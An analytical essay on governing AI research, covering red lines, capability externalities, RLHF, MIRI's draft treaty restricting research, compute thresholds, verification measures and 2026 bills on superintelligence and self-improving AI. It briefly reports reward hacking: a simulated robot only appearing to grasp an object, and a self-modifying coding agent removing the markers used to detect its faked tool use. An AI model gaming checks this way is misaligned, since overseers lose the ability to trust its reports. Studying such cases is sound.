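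6. manipulating large populations with persuasion that demonstrably exceeds expert human level

The other four concern the behaviour of AI systems. They would prohibit:

1. the uncontrolled release of cyber agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure
2. the deployment of systems that help develop weapons of mass destruction or violate the biological and chemical weapons conventions
3. the development and deployment of systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation
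4. the development of systems that nobody can immediately shut down if meaningful human control is lost

Only the examples about self-replication and shutdown mention development. The other eight are about deployment, release or use, so a laboratory could do all the research leading up to them without breaking the rule. This makes the list a poor guide to research, though leaving research out may be sensible for surveillance, where the harm comes from what a government does with the system.

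The campaign reports that the same six areas of risk came up independently in every workshop it held: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. The agreement seems looser than that, because The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a report by one of the campaign's organisers, has chapters on the first four but not the last two. Its other chapters are on critical infrastructure and on human rights and justice. *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda for the campaign, still lists "Identifying Good Red Lines" among the projects that need doing. People evidently agree more about which harms to fear than about where research should stop.

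### Weighing safety against capability

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) worry that attempts to make AI safer can backfire through capability externalities, which are increases in general AI capability that come as a side effect of safety research. They propose judging safety research by whether it improves the balance between safety and general capabilities, rather than by its safety results alone.

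The paper's running example is anomaly detection, which helps operators notice when a model meets unfamiliar situations or behaves strangely. Suppose a new method raises the share of anomalies that a model catches from 80% to 90%. If the method also makes the model much better at reasoning and coding, the model may be no safer overall. If its other abilities stay the same, the balance between safety and capability has clearly improved. The paper includes a questionnaire, the X-Risk Sheet, in which researchers assess their own safety papers, including whether the work also advances general goals such as carrying out instructions, being helpful or planning.

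Weighing a project's safety gains against its capability gains can flag research that a list of harmful outcomes would miss, because nobody has to identify a particular disaster it would cause. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn against demanding a direct link between a piece of research and a specific failure, since accidents in complex systems usually have many indirect causes. But safety and capability have no common unit, so a reviewer who finds a small gain in safety and a large gain in coding ability still has to decide how to weigh one against the other.

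*Addressing the risks of dual use research* (2025) argues that scientists are prone to mistakes when they weigh the risks and benefits of their own work, because they are biased and have limited knowledge, and that they should share the responsibility with people better placed to do it. An X-Risk Sheet that only the researchers fill in is open to the same mistakes.

Under differential technology development, the order in which technologies arrive also matters. Nick Bostrom set out the idea in *Superintelligence*, and *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned it into a principle for funders and regulators, who would speed up technologies that reduce risk and delay those that increase it. The paper's model is the preferential support for low-emission technologies, which replace more harmful ones. In AI, a funder might pay for software that repairs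 security flaws before paying for software that finds them. The funder only needs to decide which tool it would be better to have first, not whether flaw-finding is good or bad overall.

The principle works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible, and that the principle can help even late in the spread of a harmful technology. This is an advantage over a ban, which achieves little once the knowledge is public.

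### When publication helps attackers

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) addresses the narrower question of whether publishing research helps people who want to misuse it more than it helps those trying to stop them. The benefit to attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. It also depends on whether they can use it. They may not read research, the paper may leave out things they need, or the knowledge may be defensive and hard to turn into an attack. Publication therefore most helps attackers of middling ability, who can apply an idea but couldn't have come up with it.

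Defenders also gain less if they would have found the knowledge anyway or can't apply it. Shevlane and Dafoe add three factors for defenders: how many people will work on a solution once they know about the problem, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

These factors explain why computer security researchers usually favour disclosure. A company can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user automatically. Physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is often more like the lock problem. When criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, they exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice,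 which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will harm security in a significant fraction of AI cases.

Even the comparison with software may now be too optimistic. One of the Global Call's examples is AI that finds and exploits unknown flaws faster than defenders can patch them. If that becomes common, software repairs will no longer be quick enough to make disclosure safe.

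This framework is about publication, but a reviewer could use some of it before any results exist. For example, they could judge whether people have an alternative to trusting voices without knowing how good the first voice-cloning model will be. However, Shevlane and Dafoe concentrate on deliberate misuse, and leave aside wider effects such as unemployment or military instability, as well as the economic and scientific benefits of openness.

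### Learning from human feedback

Research on learning from human feedback is a good case for these tests because researchers proposed it as safety work and it later became central to commercial chatbots. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. In their method, a person watches two short clips of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second model learns from many such choices to predict what the person will prefer, and the system trains on those predictions as its reward. With about 900 comparisons, the team taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. The safety argument was that nobody can write down a complete formula for what people want, and a powerful system that pursues a slightly wrong formula could do great harm.

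OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from InstructGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained in a similar way, that November.

A reviewer with an outcome list would almost certainly not have flagged the 2017 project. A backflipping robot crosses none of the red lines, and Grinbaum and Adomaitis's criteria are about language models, which the project didn't use. Considering the team's aims wouldn't have helped either, since the aim was safety. Williams-Jones (2026) argues in *When Intent Isn't Enough* that focusing on researchers' intentions overlooks harms that arise as research circulates and others repurpose it. Human feedback fits that description well, if its later effects were harmful.

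The capability externalities test would have helped the reviewer more. The method let people train systems on tasks for which nobody could write a scoring rule, an obvious gain in general ability. When OpenAI applied it to language models, the models became more helpful and better at following instructions, and both qualities are on Hendrycks and Mazeika's questionnaire. So the test would probably have flagged the work, but it wouldn't have settled whether the gain in safety was worth it. A funder following differential technology development couldn't advance the safety technique while holding back the commercial one, because they are the same technique.

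Christiano defended research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that the simplest plausible way to align AI is for people to evaluate its actions and train it on their evaluations. He expected this to fail when people can't judge the consequences of an action, or when a system behaves well only until it can get away with behaving badly. But he argued that researchers could hardly study remedies for these failures until the basic method worked, and many of them had thought the method impractical.

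He also thought the commercial effect was small. In his view, training a model to imitate good answers written by people works nearly as well, and companies would have developed human feedback themselves as it became more valuable. Holding it back might even have made matters worse, since people would have underestimated AI for longer and then faced a more sudden jump in its abilities. He did not defend all work on human feedback, and he rejected the idea that progress on it is automatically progress on alignment.

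Critics including Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, believe Christiano underrated the commercial effect. They argue that human feedback helped make ChatGPT a product that millions of people wanted, and that its success drew in investment and intensified the race between companies. If safety research needs time, even a modest acceleration does harm. Christiano replied that ChatGPT owed its popularity more to its conversational format and easy access than to training with human feedback.

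Other critics doubt the safety benefit, because the method rewards whatever looks good to the evaluator. OpenAI saw this in 2017, when a simulated robot meant to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Stephen Casper and colleagues catalogued many such weaknesses in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Christiano can fairly answer that he expected such failures and wanted people to start working on them.

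The InstructGPT result is good evidence that the training made models more useful, but weaker evidence about the method itself, because OpenAI also trained InstructGPT on answers written by people. Much of the remaining dispute is about Christiano's argument that others would have developed the method anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude such arguments from publication decisions and want researchers to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Hagendorff also rejects such arguments, arguing that restraint spreads by example and that it is never certain somebody else will do the work.

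Christiano is right to count what others would have done when judging how much difference the 2017 team made. That argument matters little when designing a rule that binds every laboratory, because the rule would stop the others too. It matters more for a rule in one country, which would stop only the laboratories there.

### Why lists suit pathogens better than AI

AI methods are usually more general than biological experiments. An experiment that makes a flu virus spread more easily has a fairly specific result, which a reviewer can compare with a list of harmful outcomes. A laboratory can use human feedback to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the weights can use the same method to teach the model to comply. The outcome depends on what the trainer chooses to reward, so a reviewer can't match the method alone to an item on the list.

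Biologists also work with physical material. The 2012 policy named 15 agents and toxins, so a reviewer could start by checking what a laboratory planned to use. An idea about training involves no equivalent material to check. Grinbaum and Adomaitis point to Alpaca, a capable language model from a Stanford team that showed others how to reproduce it cheaply. Alpaca overstates the problem for frontier models, because the team adapted a model that Meta had already trained at much greater expense. Large training runs need huge numbers of specialised chips, which are the nearest thing AI has to a controlled pathogen. IDAIS therefore proposed that governments register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Small experiments like the backflipping robot would fall far below any such threshold.

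The harm may also depend on how the method performs when someone scales it up years later. In 2019 OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in four stages over nine months because it feared that people would use the full version for disinformation. It found "minimal evidence of misuse", although Hagendorff doubted that its monitoring could detect secret or future misuse. If OpenAI was right, flagging GPT-2 was a false positive. Yet company safety frameworks now treat GPT-2's successors, which use much the same approach with far more data and computing power, as potentially dangerous. A reviewer could reasonably have called GPT-2 harmless and the research direction dangerous, and a list of harmful outcomes doesn't specify whether to judge the model or the direction.

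AI research differs from biology only in part. The mousepox experiment showed that biologists also have to consider whether a method could be used on other pathogens. And because the 2026 US policy doesn't list agents, biology reviewers face some of the same vagueness.

### A list that only triggers review

Grinbaum and Adomaitis reply to much of this by arguing that classifying research as dual-use doesn't mean prohibiting it, and might lead only to voluntary commitments or self-regulation by the industry. A vague list does less damage if a flag leads only to review, and the reviewers can then weigh benefit against harm, which isn't possible with the list alone.

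This is a good reply if the list stays short enough for people to read the plans properly. A list that flags all research on language models would give any committee more plans than it could review. Grinbaum and Adomaitis report that earlier guidelines in biology had little lasting effect on science, partly because scientists couldn't apply the wording. The guidelines had them consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible", across fourteen categories of damage. They also note that biology's rules work largely through government funding, while private companies pay for most of the work on generative AI. A committee that can't withhold money needs some other power, or the company's consent.

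A list meant only to prompt review can also stop research, as it did when NIH suspended flagged projects in 2025 before anyone had properly reviewed them. Anyone proposing a review-only list for AI should therefore specify how long a review may take and whether the work can continue during it.

The trigger for review would work better if it relied on facts visible in a proposal, such as the amount of computing power or a plan to apply an existing method to a much larger model. In 2017 a reviewer would have had little reason to delay work on a backflipping robot. Review would have been more useful when OpenAI applied the robot's training method to large language models, because by then the reviewer could have measured how much the method improved safety and how much it improved general usefulness. A rule requiring review at that step would have worked even if no one had foreseen ChatGPT.

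## Should research be restricted because it makes frontier models more capable?

The amount of computing power an AI project uses is one of the few things a reviewer can check before there are any results. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it, so a limit that works today may be useless in a few years. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) conclude that governments would also have to restrict the research behind these improvements. They want to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until somebody can build it safely. Their draft treaty contains probably the broadest test anyone has proposed for flagging AI research in advance. Research is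 flagged if it would make general-purpose models more capable, and a reviewer doesn't have to identify a particular harm.

### What the draft treaty restricts

Under a proposed treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit computing power and research. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the treaty would prohibit another run that large. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip widely used for AI, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

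The research restrictions are in Article VIII, which exists in two versions. The broader one, *Article VIII*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It restricts five categories of research:

1. improvements to the methods used to create frontier models, if they would make models more capable or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use
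2. methods for spreading training across many locations, or for training on widely available or consumer hardware
3. kinds of AI other than machine learning
4. advances in manufacturing AI-relevant chips or their components
5. the design of faster or more efficient AI chips

The version by Scher and colleagues has four categories, none specifically for other kinds of AI, although the article can still cover them. The first category is also worded more narrowly, covering a new training method only if it "significantly" increases capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically" reduces the computing power needed to get there. The article expressly permits research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, as long as it doesn't advance general cognitive abilities.

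Under the website's version, a reviewer could flag the project from the first section, in which a model rewrites its own training code, because it aims to improve the way frontier models are made. The narrower version spares some harmless work, but the reviewer would have to predict how large the improvement will be, which neither the reviewer nor the team knows. A rule about methods might have avoided this forecasting problem.

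If research were flagged as restricted, the coalition's research division would classify it as either controlled or banned. Controlled research could continue while governments monitored it and made it available to the division for review. Governments would have to prevent banned research altogether, and nobody could fund, teach or publish it. Article VIII doesn't assign any type of research to either class. It leaves that to the division, in which every member country has a representative. The division could later move the boundary between the classes or change the definition of restricted research, following a procedure set out in another article, and researchers could ask it to do so.

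### Why MIRI would restrict research as well as computing power

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They support it anyway, arguing that models improve through both more computing power and better methods, so progress will continue if a government limits only one.

They describe three ways this could happen. The first is steady improvement. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. The second is a sudden jump. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress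 at once. Another jump could undermine the treaty with little warning. Third, a different kind of AI might succeed with far less computing power than machine learning needs, and monitoring large clusters wouldn't reveal it.

More recent estimates of the steady improvement are higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. It fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year, depending on how the results were combined. The forecast for the following year was a factor of about 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is a factor of about 10 per year, with a range of 2 to 50.

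Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^24 operations to train when the treaty begins. The table shows how long it would take at each of these rates for the requirement to fall to 10^22, below which nobody needs permission.

| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Basis | Time until no permission is needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues | 4 years 2 months |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | 2 years |
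| 20 times | MIRI's forecast | 1 year 6 months |
| 60 times | MIRI's highest overall estimate | 1 year 1 month |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a fixed limit wouldn't last through a halt that MIRI thinks may need to continue for decades. The coalition could lower the limit every year, but it would then have to find and inspect smaller and smaller clusters.

However, the higher rates may not apply during a halt. Epoch AI warns that the estimates rely on few models and doubtful statistical assumptions, and that developers sometimes tune models to the benchmarks used to measure them. Epoch also thinks that much of the progress comes from better training data rather than better algorithms, and such data can come from stronger models. In an early demonstration, a small model called DistilBERT was trained to imitate a larger one and kept 97% of its abilities for about 3% of the training computation.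 If nobody may train stronger models, developers will have no new ones to imitate, and catching up should take longer. That would give the treaty more time, though probably not decades.

Data also makes the research restrictions harder to write. *Article II*, which contains the definitions in the website's version, includes choosing and generating data among the methods used to create frontier models. That closes a loophole, but companies of all kinds clean and select data, and it may be hard to tell when that work helps build a better general-purpose model.

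### How much computing power does a new idea need?

If researchers needed huge clusters to invent better training methods, a limit on computing power would restrict that research too, and there would be little reason for a separate ban. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), who also co-wrote the treaty, tested whether they do. He listed 36 innovations behind the pretraining, or initial large-scale training, of two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the operations used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it and estimated the capacity of the hardware.

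A team limited to eight H100s could still have produced about half of the innovations. A quarter used almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and didn't require training a whole model. The transformer's inventors used eight older chips with less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100 combined. Their experiments took about 4 × 10^19 operations, 250 times less than the treaty's proposed monitoring threshold, so a reviewer relying on computing power would have missed one of the most important inventions in modern AI.

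Barnett concludes that limits on computing power alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He acknowledges gaps in his figures, which cover only published research on pretraining. They leave out failed experiments, which papers seldom report, and often the later work that showed an idea still worked in large models. However, researchers with less computing power would probably use it more carefully, so some innovations might have needed even less than the papers reported.

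Innovations are also requiring more computation. Among those that needed a significant amount, the number of operations grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the trend continued to 2028, the median innovation would take around 1,000 H100s and 10^24 operations, and a limit on computing power would apply to many more innovations.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a different reason to think that computing power matters. Ho and colleagues had estimated that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this gain, Gundlach's team swapped out a small transformer's improvements one at a time and measured how much more computing power it then needed to perform equally well. Most improvements reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together, including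 the move to the transformer itself, reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

The team then compared transformers with LSTMs, the older networks they replaced, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. The team extrapolated that the factor would be about 350 at the scale of 2023. Chinchilla scaling, a better way of dividing computing power between larger models and more data, also helped more at large scales. These two changes accounted for 88% of the progress that the team could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

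This finding makes a limit on computing power look more useful, because people who discover a better method can't get its full benefit without a large cluster. But it also means that research is harder to flag in advance. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an important innovation may look modest in small experiments, or even make small models worse. A reviewer who saw only the early results could easily let it through.

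The extrapolation is a weak point because, as Epoch AI notes, the experiments used at most about 10^18 operations, while the conclusions extend to 10^23. Ho and colleagues had considered the same effect and found it negligible in their data. The cause of the effect is also uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past innovations favoured large models, but suggests that this may be because developers expected to have more computing power every year. Under a strict limit on computing power, they might look for methods that suit small models instead. Barnett expects a similar shift.

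The two studies are compatible because inventing a method can take far less compute than getting its full benefit. The transformer took little compute to invent and became much more valuable as models grew. The treaty's limits are fairly generous. Sixteen H100s could perform 10^22 operations in about a week at their full rated speed, or about two weeks at half that speed. That is close to the 2023 scale in Gundlach and colleagues' analysis, at which they estimate the transformer's advantage was already enormous. A small team could therefore discover something comparable without using a monitored cluster or asking permission for a training run. MIRI is probably right that these limits would leave a good deal of capability research untouched, but a research ban might not stop that work either, because work on such small clusters would be hard to detect.

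### Banning superintelligence by name

Two bills introduced in September 2026 would instead ban the systems such research could produce. The British bill, from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 members of Parliament's two houses had asked the prime minister to support it. The government opposed the bill, which was due for its second reading on 13 November.

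Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the American bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The second covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. The first is much easier to meet. A prosecutor could argue that some current models already meet it, even though there are many tasks where they don't match people.

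An outcome ban is attractive because it targets what people fear and leaves other research alone. But a reviewer can't tell from a proposal whether a new training method will eventually lead to superintelligence, so the reviewer has little to check unless the team announces that as its goal.

Katalina Hernandez (2025), in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, makes a related legal objection to proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI) that define it as whatever AI could lead to human extinction. She argues that if a law identifies what it forbids only by the catastrophe, nobody can enforce it until the catastrophe has happened. Vague definitions are tolerable in ordinary law because society survives a court's mistake about, say, whether a killing was murder or manslaughter. She also expects companies to work as close to the limits of a vague ban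 as they can, much as multinationals avoid tax while stopping short of evasion, and to treat any fines as a business expense.

Hernandez draws on nuclear arms control, which sets thresholds for what makes a weapon possible, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or a missile that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. For AI, she offers illustrative thresholds based on a system's ability to do things like copy itself, acquire resources or systematically deceive people. She is wary of relying on computing power. She expects politicians to choose it because it's easy to measure, and companies to find ways around it.

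Her objection is strongest against a ban defined purely by extinction. The second American definition is based on a system's abilities, so in principle a court could apply it before anyone was harmed. The penalties also go beyond fines, to as much as 20 years in prison (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). But her own thresholds would be little help to a reviewer who has only a proposal. Inspectors can weigh plutonium before anyone builds a bomb, but they can't test whether a model deceives people until someone has trained it.

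The American bill also uses criteria besides the outcome. It would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new federal department had staff and rules. Companies would then need a charter to build advanced AI and would have to submit plans before development. The bill also names "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify the system's own functions. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on systems with these characteristics, whereas Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. A ban could cover many existing language models, since they can deceive people to some extent. The requirement to submit plans comes closest to an advance test, but the department would still have to decide what to look for.

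The website version of MIRI's treaty also defines superintelligence by outcome, as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. But anyone who breaks the treaty's training limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build it. An inspector would only have to show that a training run was too large, which is much easier than showing what the model would have become.

### How would anyone check?

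A rule about methods is also harder to enforce than a rule about large clusters, because a small experiment may leave little trace. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help, but leaves open which research a treaty should restrict.

The measures fall into four groups. Eight target secret projects and include whistleblower protection, intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers, international search warrants and sting operations. Another twelve apply to organisations that declare themselves because their legitimate work is close to what is banned. These include resident auditors, AI systems that read the organisation's code, and reviews of research plans before work starts and of papers before publication. Five measures concern how known chips are used. For example, inspectors might check large training runs for unfamiliar methods,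 so that a team with a secret discovery couldn't use it on a monitored cluster. The last three would prevent the development or spread of algorithms, data and AI systems that can do research.

Checking research plans happens before any results exist. Scher thinks it would mainly stop people from breaking the rules by accident and make it harder for others to claim that their violations were accidental. He concedes that predicting what research will lead to is "inherently difficult".

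Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. He knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of about eight H100s in the world. Secret projects currently need skilled people as well as chips, and those people can reveal the project. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier research, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. But if AI systems learn to do the research themselves, a secret project will need only chips, and there may be nobody to interview or blow the whistle.

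Even imperfect enforcement could have a large effect, because most researchers and companies obey the law and investors avoid illegal work. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. He is also unsure how easy verification would be overall.

The answer is more uncertain if the restriction's boundary is left undefined, because some boundaries are much easier to check than others. If a treaty banned all new training, software could look for signs that a cluster was training a model rather than running one. Scher doubts that most realistic definitions would be this easy to enforce. A rule that allowed medical models but banned better general-purpose ones would require inspectors to understand what each experiment was for. Narrower restrictions need more intrusive inspection, though they do less damage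 to harmless research.

### Breadth, surveillance and other kinds of AI

The most obvious objection is that the treaty would flag much useful work. It would restrict research that makes training cheaper, even though such research saves electricity and lets smaller universities take part. It would often flag safety research too. Learning from human feedback, for example, made language models more useful as well as easier to steer. The restrictions on chip manufacturing could also affect ordinary electronics, because some of the same processes make chips for smartphones.

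Scher and colleagues reply that the restrictions have to be "somewhat broad within AI" but should do negligible damage outside it. They rely on the exemption for particular applications, such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. This would protect many harmless projects, but it could also exempt work that leads to important discoveries. The transformer's inventors were working mainly on machine translation, which looks like a particular application, and the 2017 paper on human feedback described training a simulated robot to do a backflip. A reviewer might well have exempted both. The treaty requires each country to set up a secure way to report and contain accidental discoveries. This depends on researchers recognising what they have found and keeping quiet about it.

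The treatment of other kinds of AI is harder to defend in the website's version. Read literally, its third category covers a student's hand-written logic program as well as a serious rival to machine learning. Scher and colleagues would allow restrictions on other approaches that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Their examples include rule-based AI and connectomics, the mapping of connections in the brain, which neuroscientists pursue for reasons unrelated to AI. MIRI's concern is reasonable, since a successful alternative might need so little computing power that monitoring chips would be useless. But the less anyone knows about an approach, the harder it is to judge how likely it is to succeed, so much would depend on how cautious the research division was.

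Another objection is that enforcement would threaten civil liberties. Governments would interview researchers, place auditors in some organisations and monitor where people with relevant experience work. *Article IX* on the book's website would also allow monitoring of their "whereabouts". These measures could apply to people who had done nothing wrong, because they cover anyone who used to work on a restricted topic or now works on a related one. The ban on teaching and publishing is equally far-reaching. Scher and colleagues cite American nuclear law, under which some information is secret from the moment somebody produces it, but they acknowledge that the law's constitutionality is unresolved. The US government sued the magazine *The Progressive* in 1979 over an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. They also cite export controls on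 cryptography, which the government later mostly abandoned. That precedent is evidence that governments can claim such powers, but not that the powers work.

The treaty's proponents accept that governments could abuse it, and suggest shared international control, narrowly defined powers and transparency as safeguards. Scher's later paper lists political repression and the suppression of legitimate research among the dangers. The proponents argue that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This argument is strong for someone who expects superintelligence soon and doubts that anyone can make it safe. Someone who expects slower progress, or thinks that safety research can keep up, would see the surveillance and lost research as certain harms, accepted to prevent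 something that might not happen.

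## Where would a line around self-improving AI run?

MIRI's treaty would flag research that makes frontier models more capable, whether people or machines do it. Most proposals from politicians and campaigners in 2026 are narrower. They concern recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems, which then do that work better. AI already does part of this work at the leading companies, so a rule has to specify how much is too much.

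### From writing code to running the research

In the mildest case, a model writes code and a person decides what the code is for. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because its model Claude wrote much of it. The growth began in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it, and sped up in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Anthropic cautions that the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

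An agent can also edit its own scaffolding, the ordinary software around a model that supplies its prompts and tools and controls when it tries again. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues gave a coding agent access to its own source code. In each round an agent proposed a change to itself, and the researchers' program tested the new version on programming tasks. Working versions went into an archive, and any of them could be the starting point for later ones. After 80 rounds the best agent solved 50% of a sample of real software problems, up from 20%. On a second set of tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent's changes to itself included better editing tools and a step that produces several solutions and picks one.

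The language model inside the agent never changed, so the agent only got better at using abilities the model already had. But some of the gain came from recursion. When the researchers had the original agent make all the changes, the results improved less.

One version also cheated when the researchers asked it to stop faking tool use. It got a perfect score by removing the markers they used to detect the faking.

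*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that changes the model itself. The model reads a passage, writes its own training material about it, and updates its weights by training on that material. It then answers questions without seeing the passage, and a reward for good answers teaches it to write more useful material. It scored 33.5% when it trained on the bare passage and 47% when it trained on material it had learned to write, slightly better than with material from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. On a small set of simplified visual puzzles, where the model also chose some of its own training settings, the reward raised its success rate from 20% to 72.5%. However, new updates tended to make it forget what it had learned from earlier ones, so it could not simply keep improving.

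Neither system produced a better frontier model. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, came closer. It found a faster way to do one of the calculations used in training Gemini, Google's main model, and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Because AlphaEvolve ran on Gemini, this was a complete loop of self-improvement, though the gain was very small.

In the full research cycle, AI would choose the questions, design and run the experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next. IFP describes an Anthropic project in which models proposed and tested hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The models achieved a 97% performance improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers with a similar amount of time, five to seven days. The models carried out most of the cycle, although people had chosen the problem. In a simple forecasting model by the evaluation group METR,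 which IFP also cites, AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

### What the 2026 proposals would restrict

Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would draw the line based on what a model does. When Stan reported on the bill on 29 September, Khanna had released only a summary and had not yet introduced it, so its terms here come from press accounts. It would ban any model that can "recursively self-improve" or that changes its own "core objectives, containment or shutdown controls" without human involvement. Developers could resume such work only after federal safeguards are in place and a new agency approves.

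California went further in November, when Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that would give the state power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) describes this as a scenario in which a model "can design its own successor without human input". Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

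California state senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on 7 December, with the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as a sponsor. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would limit the share of computing power that companies could devote to work in which AI systems build more capable successors. It would also make companies wait before using a new model internally to train others. The state's emergency services office would review both limits every quarter. Companies would publish monthly reports on how they divide computing power between safety and capabilities, and independent evaluators would check the reports. Becker expects the bill to apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories, which he hasn't named.

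Senator Josh Becker's *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* calls the bill "pacing" legislation, and CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) calls its provisions "speed limits". But KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) says a package introduced the same day would establish a "temporary moratorium" on self-improving AI, which would be much stricter than a cap.

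The word "pacing" comes from the AI company employees' July letter, which asked for "technical and governance tools" to pace automated AI development. The letter sets no threshold, and it asks for the ability to slow down rather than for a slowdown. IFP notes that many policies would satisfy the request.

International statements followed in September. CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), dated 24 September, urges governments to "limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) until it can be done safely". The three civil society groups object that companies now "set, measure, and judge their own limits". They want governments to turn those limits into a common threshold that an independent party can verify, but they don't say what it should be.

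More than 27 heads of state and government signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* at about the same time. The civil society groups summarize it as a call for AI to remain under human control, a broader aim than limiting self-improvement. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) welcomed the leaders' call for an international institution. But Brakel, who directs policy at the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, also wanted countries to press companies to limit self-improvement immediately, as the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had urged.

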